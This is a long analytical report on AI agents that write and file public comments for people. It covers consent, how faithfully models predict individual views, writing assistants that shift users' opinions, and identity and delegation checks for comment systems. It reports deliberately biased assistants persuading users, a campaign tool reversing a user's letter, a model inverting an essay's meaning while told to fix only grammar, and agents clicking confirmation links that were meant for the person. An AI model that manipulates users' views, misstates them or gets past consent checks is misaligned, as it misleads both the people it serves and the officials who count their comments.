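A chance to review protects people only if they take it, and many don't. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which should have taken at least 15 minutes to read. The terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed clauses like this.

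If 1,000 opponents of the merger had typed what Antell typed, and three-quarters had sent the draft unread, Bonta would have received 750 letters supporting the merger from people who opposed it. The share sending it unread would probably be lower, because a letter to an official is short and carries the sender's name, while terms of service are long, dull and much the same everywhere.

Phone permission prompts are closer in length to Brandt's approval card. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions list when installing an app. But these lists described what software could do with the phone, and people may care more about what software tells the government.

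The way a tool presents the text also matters. Nili Steinfeld tracked people's eye movements in a 2016 experiment and found that they read a privacy policy fairly carefully when it appeared on the screen by default. When they could agree without opening it, most skipped it. Brandt's click is therefore better evidence that she read the comment if the prompt shows the whole text above the button than if it offers a link, though it doesn't prove that she did.

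Reading a statement may not be enough to authorize it either. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) had 160 people in Sweden rate moral statements on a paper survey, then used a magician's trick to reverse the meaning of two of them. The researchers asked participants to read the altered statements aloud and explain their answers. About 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

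Antell spotted the reversal in her letter, but she had strong views on the merger and was testing the tool. Someone with a mild opinion might have read the same draft, found it reasonable and sent it. It would then be hard to tell whether the letter had misstated that person's view or changed it. The Swedish result also weakens the case for later approval, because people may approve a comment whose position they would not have chosen.

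Courts generally hold people to contracts they signed without reading. The rule makes sense in commerce, where courts use it to decide who bears a loss, because the other side relied on the signature and the signer could have read the contract. But an air agency that counts Brandt as a supporter of night monitoring needs to know what she thinks, and her chance to read the comment doesn't show that.

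A tool could get better evidence of authorization by asking the user to supply the important parts rather than approve them. Before drafting anything, Antell's page could have asked the user whether she wanted Bonta to continue the lawsuit or drop it, and put her answer in the first line of the letter. For testimony, Brandt could type or dictate what she saw and when. Each question adds a few seconds and will cause some people to give up. But the answers would be much stronger evidence than a tap on "Allow", because a person who isn't paying attention can approve a false statement but is unlikely to type one by accident.

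### Authority on paper

Other procedures differ in what they accept as proof that one person may act for another, because some requests are riskier than others.

Californians can appoint an "authorized agent" to ask a company what data it holds about them, or to ask it to correct or delete that data. The state's privacy regulations define the agent as a person or a business, so an AI system would not qualify, though the company running it might. The company that holds the data may require proof of the consumer's signed permission. It may also ask the consumer to prove their identity or confirm the permission directly. These checks make sense because a false request could give a stranger somebody's personal records.

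The agent may use the consumer's information only to carry out the request, verify it or prevent fraud. A similar rule for comment tools would stop a campaign from collecting Antell's story of hardship for one letter and then using it to target her with the next appeal.

The same regulations accept a standing instruction for a simpler request. Consumers can set their browser to signal every website not to sell or share their data, and businesses covered by the law must honour the signal without asking for a signature. The request never changes, and the consumer can switch the signal off. Brandt's January instruction is different because her agent writes a new argument each time and chooses what to ask for. The comparison supports a narrower standing instruction, such as one that adds her name to a fixed statement in favour of night monitoring whenever a nearby permit comes up.

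An American who wants an accountant to deal with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on their behalf normally files Form 2848, a power of attorney that must identify the kind of tax, the tax form and the years. The IRS returns forms with entries such as "all years", and does not record authority for periods more than three years after the year it receives the form. The taxpayer can revoke the authority in writing.

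An accountant can fill in every line of a tax return, but the taxpayer normally has to sign it, declaring under penalty of perjury that they have "examined this return". A representative can sign for them only in limited circumstances, such as illness or a long absence abroad. Many taxpayers no doubt sign without examining much, but the declaration gives them a reason to look and makes clear who is responsible for the figures.

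Brandt could write her instruction in a similar form, naming the factory or area, the request, the kind of agency and an expiry date. *AB 2602*, a California law on digital copies of performers, follows the same principle. Jasnow writes in *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* that the law makes consent stricter by requiring contracts for an actor's replica to include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, unless a lawyer or union represented the actor. Blanket permission to use someone's face is too vague under that law, and blanket permission to use someone's name in politics has the same defect.

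Ballot petitions leave the least room for an agent. A Californian who supports putting a new state law on the ballot must sign the petition in person and add a home address. Signers can withdraw by written request until the organisers file the petition. The petition must carry the full text of the measure and the attorney general's summary. It must also include either the campaign's largest funders or a notice that people can ask to see a list of them, a requirement similar to the condition on whose interests a tool serves.

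These rules ensure that voters have the text in front of them, but voters can still sign without reading it. The rules suit petitions because every signer supports the same words. Applying them to Brandt's comment would shut out people who need help, and would help the air agency little when it only needs to know whether her argument is right.

### A dead man's statement

All these procedures assume that somebody can give permission, but Christopher Pelkey was dead and could not authorize the AI-generated likeness of him that addressed a court in 2025. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot and killed him during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played the video of the likeness at the sentencing hearing.

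Wales had struggled to decide what to say herself, so she wrote a script that reflected her brother's forgiving nature, Copper Courier reported. Arizona lets victims give their statements in any digital format, according to the family's lawyer. The figure in the video said that AI had recreated it from Pelkey's picture and voice, and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

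The judge, Todd Lang, responded, "I loved that AI", and said he felt the forgiveness was genuine. He imposed a sentence of 10.5 years, more than the prosecutors had requested. In OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in legal cases, saw no major legal or ethical problem, partly because a judge, not a jury, watched the video. Lang's remarks suggest that such videos can influence judges too.

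Horcasitas appealed. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos at such hearings, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026). The state also argued that Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the AI video was unreliable, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. The judges wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). The AI figure had called itself "a true representation" of him, and the judges added,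 "No disclaimer could cure that error."

The court was deciding whether a defendant had received a fair sentencing, so its ruling does not govern comments to an air agency. The stakes were also much higher, since Horcasitas could have lost years of freedom because of the video. But the state defended the video by arguing that someone who knows a person well can state that person's view, which is also the best defence of an agent that comments unasked. Wales had known her brother all her life, and the court still would not treat her belief about his view as his own statement.

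Defenders of consent should agree with the court. Pelkey never gave his sister authority to speak as him, and he could neither correct the script nor withdraw it. Even if he had left instructions, an agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies. His family could still speak about him in their own names, and the judges did not object to genuine footage of him.

The same distinction applies to living people who can't consent. If Brandt's father had dementia and lived beside the factory, she could tell the air agency that he coughs at night and that she believes he would want stricter limits. The agency could weigh this as a daughter's account. An AI-written comment in his name would hide that the belief was hers. While he was still well, he could have signed a durable power of attorney, which remains valid after a person loses mental capacity. If it covered dealings with public agencies,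 his representative could file for him, but should sign as his representative.

Wales has accepted the ruling and is prepared to read the same words herself at the new sentencing hearing. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said.

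## Whether an AI agent says what the person would say

Nobody can ask Christopher Pelkey whether his sister's script was right, but a researcher can check Carol Brandt's agent by asking it where it thinks she stands on a permit and then asking her. This check matters most for her January instruction, which lets the agent take positions on permits she has never seen. If the agent often gets her positions wrong, it will file views she doesn't hold, even though she freely agreed to the arrangement. Lavi's plan for AI delegates would create the same risk in every vote.

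### How to measure fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an agent's statements match what the person it represents would say. Researchers usually measure it by collecting a person's answers to a set of questions, withholding them from the model, and counting how many the model predicts correctly.

This definition leaves out whether the answers are good for the person. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that most research judges AI representatives as delegates, by how well they reproduce people's stated preferences. It argues for also considering trustees, which would serve a person's interests even when that conflicts with those preferences. A trustee might manage Brandt's pension well, but officials read a comment in her name as what she thinks, so an agent that asked for something wiser instead would misinform them.

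A raw score means little without two comparisons. The first is how often Brandt gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, since it would be unreasonable to expect an agent to match her answers better than she does. The second is how often a simple guess is right, based on her age, sex, race and politics or on the most common answer, because an agent that can't beat that guess adds nothing useful.

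*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study to make both comparisons. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, and answered the test questions again two weeks later. The researchers then had a model imitate each person on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

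| Method of predicting a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, given demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

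Researchers often divide an agent's score by the person's own consistency. On that scale, Claude with the interview and surveys gets 92%, but the most common answer gets 75% without any information about the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the demographic guess and the person's own consistency the agent closes, which here is (72.8 − 60.4) ÷ (79.5 − 60.4), or about 65%.

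The same caution applies to the study's famous 85% figure, which *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a version in which the full agents scored 86% and demographics alone gave 74%. Digital twins, which are models of individual people, have scored similarly elsewhere. One set, built from the questionnaires of 2,058 Americans, averaged 71.7%, about 88% of the rate at which those people repeated their own answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that those twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers looked for.

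Scores also depend on how many answers a question allows. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis, finds that models with extra training can predict which of two policies a person prefers 70–77% of the time. Random guessing would get 50% on these questions but only 35% on Park and colleagues' questions, so similar percentages in the two studies do not mean similar skill.

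Park and colleagues also found that, after two weeks, people gave a different answer to about one question in five, so an instruction can become outdated quickly. Even a perfect record of what Brandt said in January would fairly often differ from what she would say in June. Some of those differences probably come from careless clicks. But if she answers a question differently each time because she has never thought about it, she has no settled view for an agent to report.

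The interviews contained the answer to only about one in ten test questions, and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For the remaining half, the model presumably relied on what people in general tend to think. It still learned something about individuals. When it had the interview and surveys, its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and those of a model that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. When it had only demographics, its answers matched the person's 61% of the time and the uninformed model's 75% of the time.

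All this detail did not help Claude predict choices that involved real money. In five games about sharing and trust, its predictions were no better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. It overestimated how much people would try to maximise their earnings. Brandt has to weigh cleaner air against her brother-in-law's wages, which is arguably closer to these games than to an opinion survey.

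### What an average can hide

Suppose a researcher asks Brandt and her agent the same ten questions about the glass factory's permit. Brandt also divides 100 points among the questions according to how much she cares about each.

| Question | Importance to Brandt | Brandt | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must monitoring cover the night? | 40 | Yes | No, daily checks in daylight are enough |
| Should the agency insist on new filters even if the factory would close? | 30 | No | Yes |
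| Eight others, such as whether to publish readings online | 30 in total | Same as agent | Same as Brandt |

The agent agrees with Brandt on eight questions out of ten, which is about as consistent as people are with themselves. Weighted by importance, its score is only 30, because the two questions it gets wrong matter most to her. A comment based on its answers would ask for the wrong kind of monitoring and put her brother-in-law out of work. A different agent could get those two questions right and five of the minor ones wrong. It would agree with her only half the time, but it would score 81 if the minor questions mattered equally, and she should much prefer it.

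The agent was right where Brandt thinks what most people near a smoky factory would think, and wrong where she differs from them. An agent like this can still score well on ordinary accuracy measures. Suppose equal numbers of people answer 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that answers 3 for everyone can't tell any two people apart, but its average error is only two-thirds of a point. That is a sixth of the scale's range, so researchers would record its accuracy as 83%.

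For this reason, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compares digital twins with their human counterparts in 19 preregistered studies, measures correlation as well as accuracy. Correlation is high only if the model gives higher answers for the people who gave higher answers themselves. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing, and found that models often achieved low average error by predicting scores close to the typical one. GPT-4, now an old model, was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

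Better information reduces this problem but does not remove it. In Park and colleagues' study, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their general ideology was 0.26. In the best simulations from Claude it was 0.38, so the simulated people's attitudes followed their ideology more closely than real people's did. Such a model could easily misread someone like Brandt, who wants strict monitoring but also wants the factory to stay open. If thousands of residents used similar agents, the neighbourhood would look more divided to the air agency than it is.

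### Letting an agent join the discussion

Surveys can't show how people feel about having an agent speak for them. In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this with 746 American adults, having registered their hypotheses in advance. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities in some area of AI policy. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each participant went through three processes in random order, on randomly chosen topics:

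- In *direct discussion*, the participant joined a text discussion with four AI agents, each playing an invented person.
- In *representation*, an agent briefly interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion.
- In the *single AI* process, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, also drawing on four mock interviews.

In direct discussion and representation, another AI system drafted the group's budget and revised it as the discussion went on.

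Participants preferred to speak for themselves. On a ten-point scale, they rated direct discussion 7.6, representation 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They judged representation slightly less fair than direct discussion, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The paper's summary reports that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, which matches the result of one satisfaction questionnaire. The same calculation gives about 58% for the direct comparison of the three processes and 40% for the ratings people gave during a process. Representation by agents scored higher than the single AI on every measure, but how close it came to direct discussion depends on the measure.

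"Direct" also has a limited meaning here, because nobody in the study talked with another person. When the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but participants had just tried the agents and had to imagine the human discussion.

People's own budgets shifted during the exercise by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part in the discussion directly and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Those who value deliberation because participants learn from it can count the 1.5-point difference as a small loss. The study had no group that only filled in the budget twice, so part of both shifts may be ordinary inconsistency. Still, a 13.9-point shift complicates representation, because the agent argued from an interview held at the start, and by the end the person might have wanted a different budget.

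Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but the researchers did not test this by having the agents predict answers that participants had given separately. Perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion. People who felt accurately represented still tended to prefer speaking for themselves. Better prediction might not satisfy the participant who wrote, "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview".

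Faithful agents can also differ in how much they achieve. In 5,947 further discussions with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions. The final budget came closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its demands in numbers or spoke later. Influence also varied by underlying model, and was highest for agents using Claude Opus 5 and lowest for those using Mistral Large.

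In a repeat of the experiment using only Gemini models, budgets were 6.2 points closer to a person's preference when their agent was in the group than when they had no part in it. Telling the agent to state numbers added about 2.5 points. Two neighbours with equally accurate agents could therefore have noticeably different influence because only one of them knew how to write the instructions.

### What models say by default

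Brandt's January instruction gave her agent a subject and a direction, and left the rest to the software. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, offer the best evidence of what a model supplies in such cases. They collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026. For their benchmark, DOCKETBench, they gave language models the proposed rules from 558 dockets and asked how each rule should change. They broke the models' comments into separate claims and compared these with what people had told the agencies.

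Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched one that a human commenter had made. Most of the others made a different point about a topic that people had raised. An agency may find these new points useful, but the models' output was a poor statement of what the public thinks, even though it imitated the style of public comments fairly well.

They were also milder than people. About 86% of the claims from GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, proposed modifying the rule, compared with 44% of human claims. Only 5% opposed a proposal outright, while 30% of human claims did. About 60% of the model's arguments concerned procedure. Less than 1% drew on experience, as an account of a dark plume at half past four would, compared with about 6% of people's arguments.

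Where a model and a person addressed the same point, the researchers checked whether their positions matched. Most models matched government bodies or industry most often and labour unions least often. Llama 3.3 matched only 26% of the unions' claims. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, which matched industry 68% of the time and unions 61%. GPT-5, released in 2025, was the newest model tested, so current models may do better.

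Telling a model to write as a union or an advocacy group raised the share of claims that matched human ones by at most 2.2 percentage points. It changed the side the model took more than the arguments it made. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from other comments raised its share from 18.1% to 24.7%. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information more than instructions.

The benchmark doesn't measure fidelity to any individual, because the models had no information about particular commenters. An agent that had interviewed Brandt would be better able to represent her. But on any point that neither her instruction nor her interview covers, the agent will use something like these defaults, and her comment will shift towards a moderate procedural amendment that she may never have considered.

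### Drafts that change the writer's mind

Asking Brandt to approve the draft may not ensure that it says what she would have said. Her approval is a good check if she already has a view, compares the draft with it and corrects the differences. But experiments on AI writing help suggest that a draft can change a person's view before they make that comparison.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Two groups wrote with GPT-3, which suggested ways to continue their sentences. Without telling them, the researchers had set it to favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other. People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as an unassisted group to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had a similar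 effect in the other direction.

The participants' opinions also changed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group. Even among people who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

In experiments with 2,582 people, some of the same researchers later extended this result to the death penalty, voting by felons and other political questions (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including people who had accepted none of its suggestions. According to the abstract of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, the effect was stronger than when people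 read the suggestions as ordinary text, and warnings before or after the task did not reduce it.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen. They showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions, asked them what they had been thinking, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. Writers then judged the suggestion instead of looking for their own idea. Topics from the suggestions appeared in the finished essays even when the writer had not accepted the suggested words. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

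The researchers deliberately biased all these assistants, so the experiments show what a campaign's tool could do, not what an ordinary chatbot does. Scientific American reports that Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, considers deliberate bias in such tools "a very plausible scenario". The software that turned Rachel Antell's letter against her own position was built for a campaign, and a subtler version would have been harder to catch.

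Ordinary chatbots distort views too, though the clearest evidence concerns how others perceive writers. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from the writer's rating of the proposition, their notes or their finished paragraph. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

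Readers who didn't know about the AI rated the views of these versions' writers as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers as 7.8 points more confident. The writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, but warning a new group about this didn't change how often they edited the text or how often they preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. The researchers halved the effect by generating several drafts and choosing the one that a trained model predicted would distort least, but people liked those drafts less.

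*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the opposite. Among 100 people writing about whether money leads to happiness, those who had a chatbot write much of the essay were far more likely to end up neutral. These people chose to rely on the chatbot, so they may already have cared less about the question. Both results could also be true if a model tends to hedge when it has to supply the opinion, as the models did in DOCKETBench, but tends to make an opinion sound stronger when it is given one.

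Even degree 1 on the scale of delegation, where AI only edits, carries some risk. Abdulhai and colleagues asked three models to revise student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, a reversal that a hurried reader could easily miss.

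These experiments undermine the usual test of fidelity. If Brandt reads a draft and says it is what she thinks, her answer counts as agreement even if the draft has just persuaded her. An agent could then score perfectly by persuading its principal of whatever it wrote. To avoid this, the researcher or the tool has to record Brandt's view before she sees any text.

People also change their minds after reading a newspaper or talking to a neighbour, and their new opinions are still considered their own. By the same reasoning, a comment that Brandt sincerely approves is hers. But such comments can mislead officials who count them. If 1,000 residents wrote with a tool as biased as the one in the 2023 study, about 100 more of them might favour its side than otherwise would, and all 100 would sincerely approve their comments. A neighbour's arguments might sway one person as much, but they would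 not shift a whole district in the same direction unnoticed.

Naaman uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows where an idea came from. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study also wrote their own paragraphs first, and most still chose the AI version. So writing first doesn't prevent distortion, but it leaves a record that Brandt, or the air agency, can check the draft against.

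### Which questions to leave to an agent

Park and colleagues' agents drew on a long interview and many survey answers, yet got more than a quarter of their predictions wrong. A comment usually takes several positions, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong. If each of five positions independently had a 72.8% chance of being right, all five would be right only about 20% of the time. If the agent instead used Brandt's own answers from two weeks earlier, each would have a 79.5% chance of still holding, and all five would hold only 32% of the time. Questions about permits may be easier or harder to predict than those in the survey, and the positions in one comment are rarely independent. Even so, a long comment built from predictions is likely to contain something its principal would reject.

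That is another reason to keep standing instructions narrow. An agent that only repeats Brandt's request for night monitoring doesn't have to predict what she would say, though it should check occasionally that she still wants the monitoring.

The agent should consult the person it represents when a permit brings two things she wants into conflict, or when it must choose between amending and opposing a proposal. Models are weakest on these choices, which are often the ones people care about most. The agent should also ask her about anything she has seen for herself.

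An agent might be able to tell when it needs to ask the person it represents. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which models given people's votes on some policy statements predicted their votes on others, with confidence that matched their accuracy. An agent with that ability could act when it was nearly certain and otherwise ask Brandt. The same paper notes that models can predict the views of majority groups better than those of minorities, so people with unusual opinions would have to answer more questions, though that seems better than having an agent misrepresent them.

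Predictions are more useful for groups than for individuals. In the thesis on augmented democracy, adding a model's predictions to a survey of less than 30% of a population gave a better estimate of what the whole population wanted than the survey alone. An air agency could use this method to estimate what a district's residents think, provided it called the result an estimate and did not file the predictions as residents' comments.

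The evidence supports degree 5 least, because an agent that comments unasked also has to judge whether Brandt wants to take a public position at all. Researchers in these studies always asked people questions and recorded their answers, so the results don't show whether a model can tell when someone would rather keep quiet.

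## Ways to verify that a person consented

Suppose Carol Brandt's agent reports her views on the glass factory perfectly. The air agency still receives only a comment with her name on it, and a neighbour could have sent the same comment without asking her. To verify that she consented, the agency needs evidence from outside the text, and providing it must not be so tiresome that Brandt gives up.

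### Five things to prove

An official might want to establish five things about the comment:

- A human being acted.
- That human is not also behind other comments in the file.
- She is Carol Brandt.
- She approved this text.
- She understood it.

Proving one of these does not prove the rest. A neighbour who types a single comment in Brandt's name is human and distinct from every other submitter. Brandt could prove her identity with a passport and then sign a page she hasn't read.

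The table compares six checks. A CAPTCHA is a test for bots, like the one Regulations.gov uses. A government electronic identity is an official card or login that works online. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, without revealing their identity. A delegation credential is a signed digital record of who authorized which agent to do what, and until when.

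| Check | A human acted | Distinct from other submitters | The person named | Approved this text | Understood it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Weak evidence | No | No | No | No |
| Email or text-message confirmation | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Only if the address is known to be hers | If the message includes the text | No |
| Contacting a sample afterwards | For those who reply | For those who reply | If the agency finds the address independently | If the agency shows them the text | If the agency asks questions about it |
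| Government electronic identity | Yes, unless she shared her login | Yes | Yes | Only if she signs the text | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, unless she lent it | Yes, within one issuer | No | No | No |
| Delegation credential | When she signs it | If it rests on a check of identity or personhood | If it rests on a check of identity | The text, or limits on it | No |

### What a human check lets through

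According to Planning Magazine, H.R. 9643 would require federal agencies to check whether a submitter is human, and the South Coast air district is considering human verification for all submissions. Even a perfect check for a human submitter would be a poor way to sort comments.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments. The people named authorized 900 of them, sending 600 themselves and having agents send the other 300. The remaining 100 are forgeries, 60 filed by software and 40 pasted in by people. A check that rejects comments filed by software would reject 360 comments, 300 of which (83%) were authorized. It would accept the 40 forgeries that people pasted in, so the share of forgeries among accepted comments would be about 6%, down from 10% of all comments received.

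CAPTCHAs are a weak check. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), a large group that included researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft, point out that AI systems can solve them. Bots can also pass the puzzle to a person who solves it for a fraction of a cent. At that price, a million puzzles would cost less than $10,000. The broadband industry's net neutrality campaign paid about 50 cents per comment, so a CAPTCHA would have raised its costs by less than 2%.

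### A link in an email

The UK Parliament's petitions site asks signers for a name, an email address and a postcode, and has them declare that they are eligible. It then emails them a link and counts the signature only after somebody clicks it.

Clicking an emailed confirmation link shows that somebody controls the mailbox, which may not belong to the person named. In June 2016 the House of Commons Petitions Committee removed about 77,000 signatures that it considered fraudulent from a petition for a second referendum on leaving the European Union. The petition eventually drew more than four million signatures, so the fraud made little difference. A light check is reasonable for these petitions because a successful one leads at most to a debate.

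AI agents weaken this check in a new way, because an agent connected to Brandt's inbox can open the message and click the link itself. Codes sent by text message have a similar weakness if the agent can read her texts. Adler and colleagues also note that people can easily acquire virtual phone numbers in bulk.

New Mexico adopted a version of email confirmation after the complaints about Project Jupiter. Since 7 August 2026, anyone who gives an email address when commenting through the state's portal has received an automatic message that lets them confirm the comment or tell the New Mexico Environment Department that they did not "submit or authorize" it. Because the wording includes "authorize", a resident whose agent filed the comment can truthfully confirm it.

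A confirmation email could have helped in some of the New Mexico cases. A CAPTCHA would not have stopped a canvasser from filling in the form, but residents who had given canvassers an email address could have used the confirmation email to disown the letter. The department said that people named on the roughly 42 suspect comments would have received such emails immediately, but that is true only if the comment included the person's own address. A forger who invents an address can confirm the comment himself, and one who leaves the address blank triggers no email.

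The department did not explain in its announcement how it would treat comments that nobody confirms or disowns. The choice could change the total considerably. Suppose 1,000 people sent genuine comments and a forger sent 100 more using the real addresses of people who had not agreed. If 700 of the genuine commenters confirm and 50 of the forger's victims object, 350 comments are left without a reply. Counting them would include 50 forgeries, while excluding them would leave out 300 genuine comments. The department would do better to report them separately as unconfirmed and still read their arguments.

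### Checking names against a register

The European Union has a stricter procedure for the European Citizens' Initiative, through which a million citizens can ask the European Commission to propose a law. The signers must include a minimum number from each of at least a quarter of the member states. Each signer completes a statement of support with their full name and, depending on their nationality, either their address and date of birth or an identity number. Many can use a national electronic identity instead. National authorities then have three months to verify the statements, and may check only a random sample.

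Sampling works better here than it did at South Coast, where hardly anyone answered the district's messages. Officials can compare a statement with a population register without a reply from the signer. If they check 500 of 50,000 statements and 5% fail, they can be fairly confident that between 3% and 7% of all the statements are invalid.

However, a sample is poor at finding people who signed twice. If 5,000 people each submitted two of those 50,000 statements, 10% of the total would be duplicates. A 1% sample would have only a one in 10,000 chance of including both statements from any particular person. It would contain half a pair on average, and would have about a 60% chance of containing none. Officials should have software compare the entire file for duplicates, which takes little effort, and use the sample for checks against the register.

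Even a perfect match shows only that the person exists and is eligible to sign. The companies behind the broadband industry's fake comments copied real people's names and addresses, which would often have matched a register. An identity number is harder to obtain, but a forger with a stolen database may have that too.

Electronic identity systems check consent by requiring the signer to use something that only they should have, such as a card and a PIN. Estonians can use their national identity cards to sign important contracts online. The drawback is that the card identifies the person who used it, and Adler and colleagues observe that systems like Estonia's do not aim to hide this.

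### A real person, but not a named one

A personhood credential would provide less information. To get one, Brandt would complete some offline step, such as appearing in person or presenting a physical document. Adler and colleagues rely on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break well-designed cryptography. The issuer, which could be a government or a private body, would give each eligible person at most one credential.

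Brandt could then prove to a website that she holds a valid credential without showing the credential itself. She would use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Each website would know her by a different pseudonym, and neither the websites nor the issuer could use the credential to link her pseudonyms.

An air agency could adapt this to individual permits. Brandt's phone would combine a secret number in her credential with the docket's number to produce a code. The same two numbers always give the same code, so the agency would notice a second comment from her on the glass factory. Her comment on another permit would carry a different code, which nobody could link to the first.

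This is a good way to count anonymous people, but it doesn't stop someone else from using Brandt's name. A neighbour could prove with his own credential that he is a real person and then type "Carol Brandt" into the form, almost as easily as if no credential were required. He would find it much harder to do the same for everyone else on the street.

Adler and colleagues favour having several credential issuers, so that no single organisation controls who can take part online. But if the air agency accepted credentials from four issuers, one person could be counted four times. Even then, faking the industry campaign's 8.5 million comments would have required credentials from more than two million people. An agency that needs an exact count would have to accept only one issuer, and that issuer would then control who can comment.

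They also suggest attaching a personhood credential to an AI agent to show that a real person stands behind it. A website could suspend that person's credential if the agent misbehaved. That threat makes sense for an online marketplace, but air agencies must accept public comments, so an agency could hardly bar Brandt from commenting on future permits because her software once filed a bad comment.

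### A delegation credential for the glass factory

Neither an electronic identity nor a personhood credential shows what Brandt told her agent to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a record that would. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website through another or give an app access to their calendar. For the permit, Brandt's record might contain the following:

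| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | Carol Brandt |
| Agent | The identifier of her assistant |
| Docket | The glass factory's Title V renewal |
| Position | Require smoke monitoring at night |
| Facts the agent may state | She often sees a dark plume at 4:30 a.m. |
| Expiry | The last day for comments |
| Limit | One submission |

The process would have six steps:

1. **Brandt proves who she is.** She signs in to an identity provider, such as a state service that has checked her driving licence. The provider issues a signed file, called an ID token, that vouches for her identity.
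2. **She registers her agent.** A second token identifies the agent and can describe what it is able to do.
3. **She signs the record.** She can give her instruction in ordinary language, and software turns it into the fields above for her to correct. Her device then adds a digital signature that requires her private key. The record also contains a hash of each token. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
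4. **The agent files the comment.** It sends the text to the air agency together with the record and the tokens.
5. **The air agency checks the record.** Its software verifies the signature, the agent, the docket and the expiry date. It asks whether Brandt has revoked the record and whether anyone has already used it.
6. **Brandt receives a copy.** The agency sends it to an address that the identity provider holds, because an address that the agent supplied might lead back to the agent. She can disown the comment, or correct it before the deadline.

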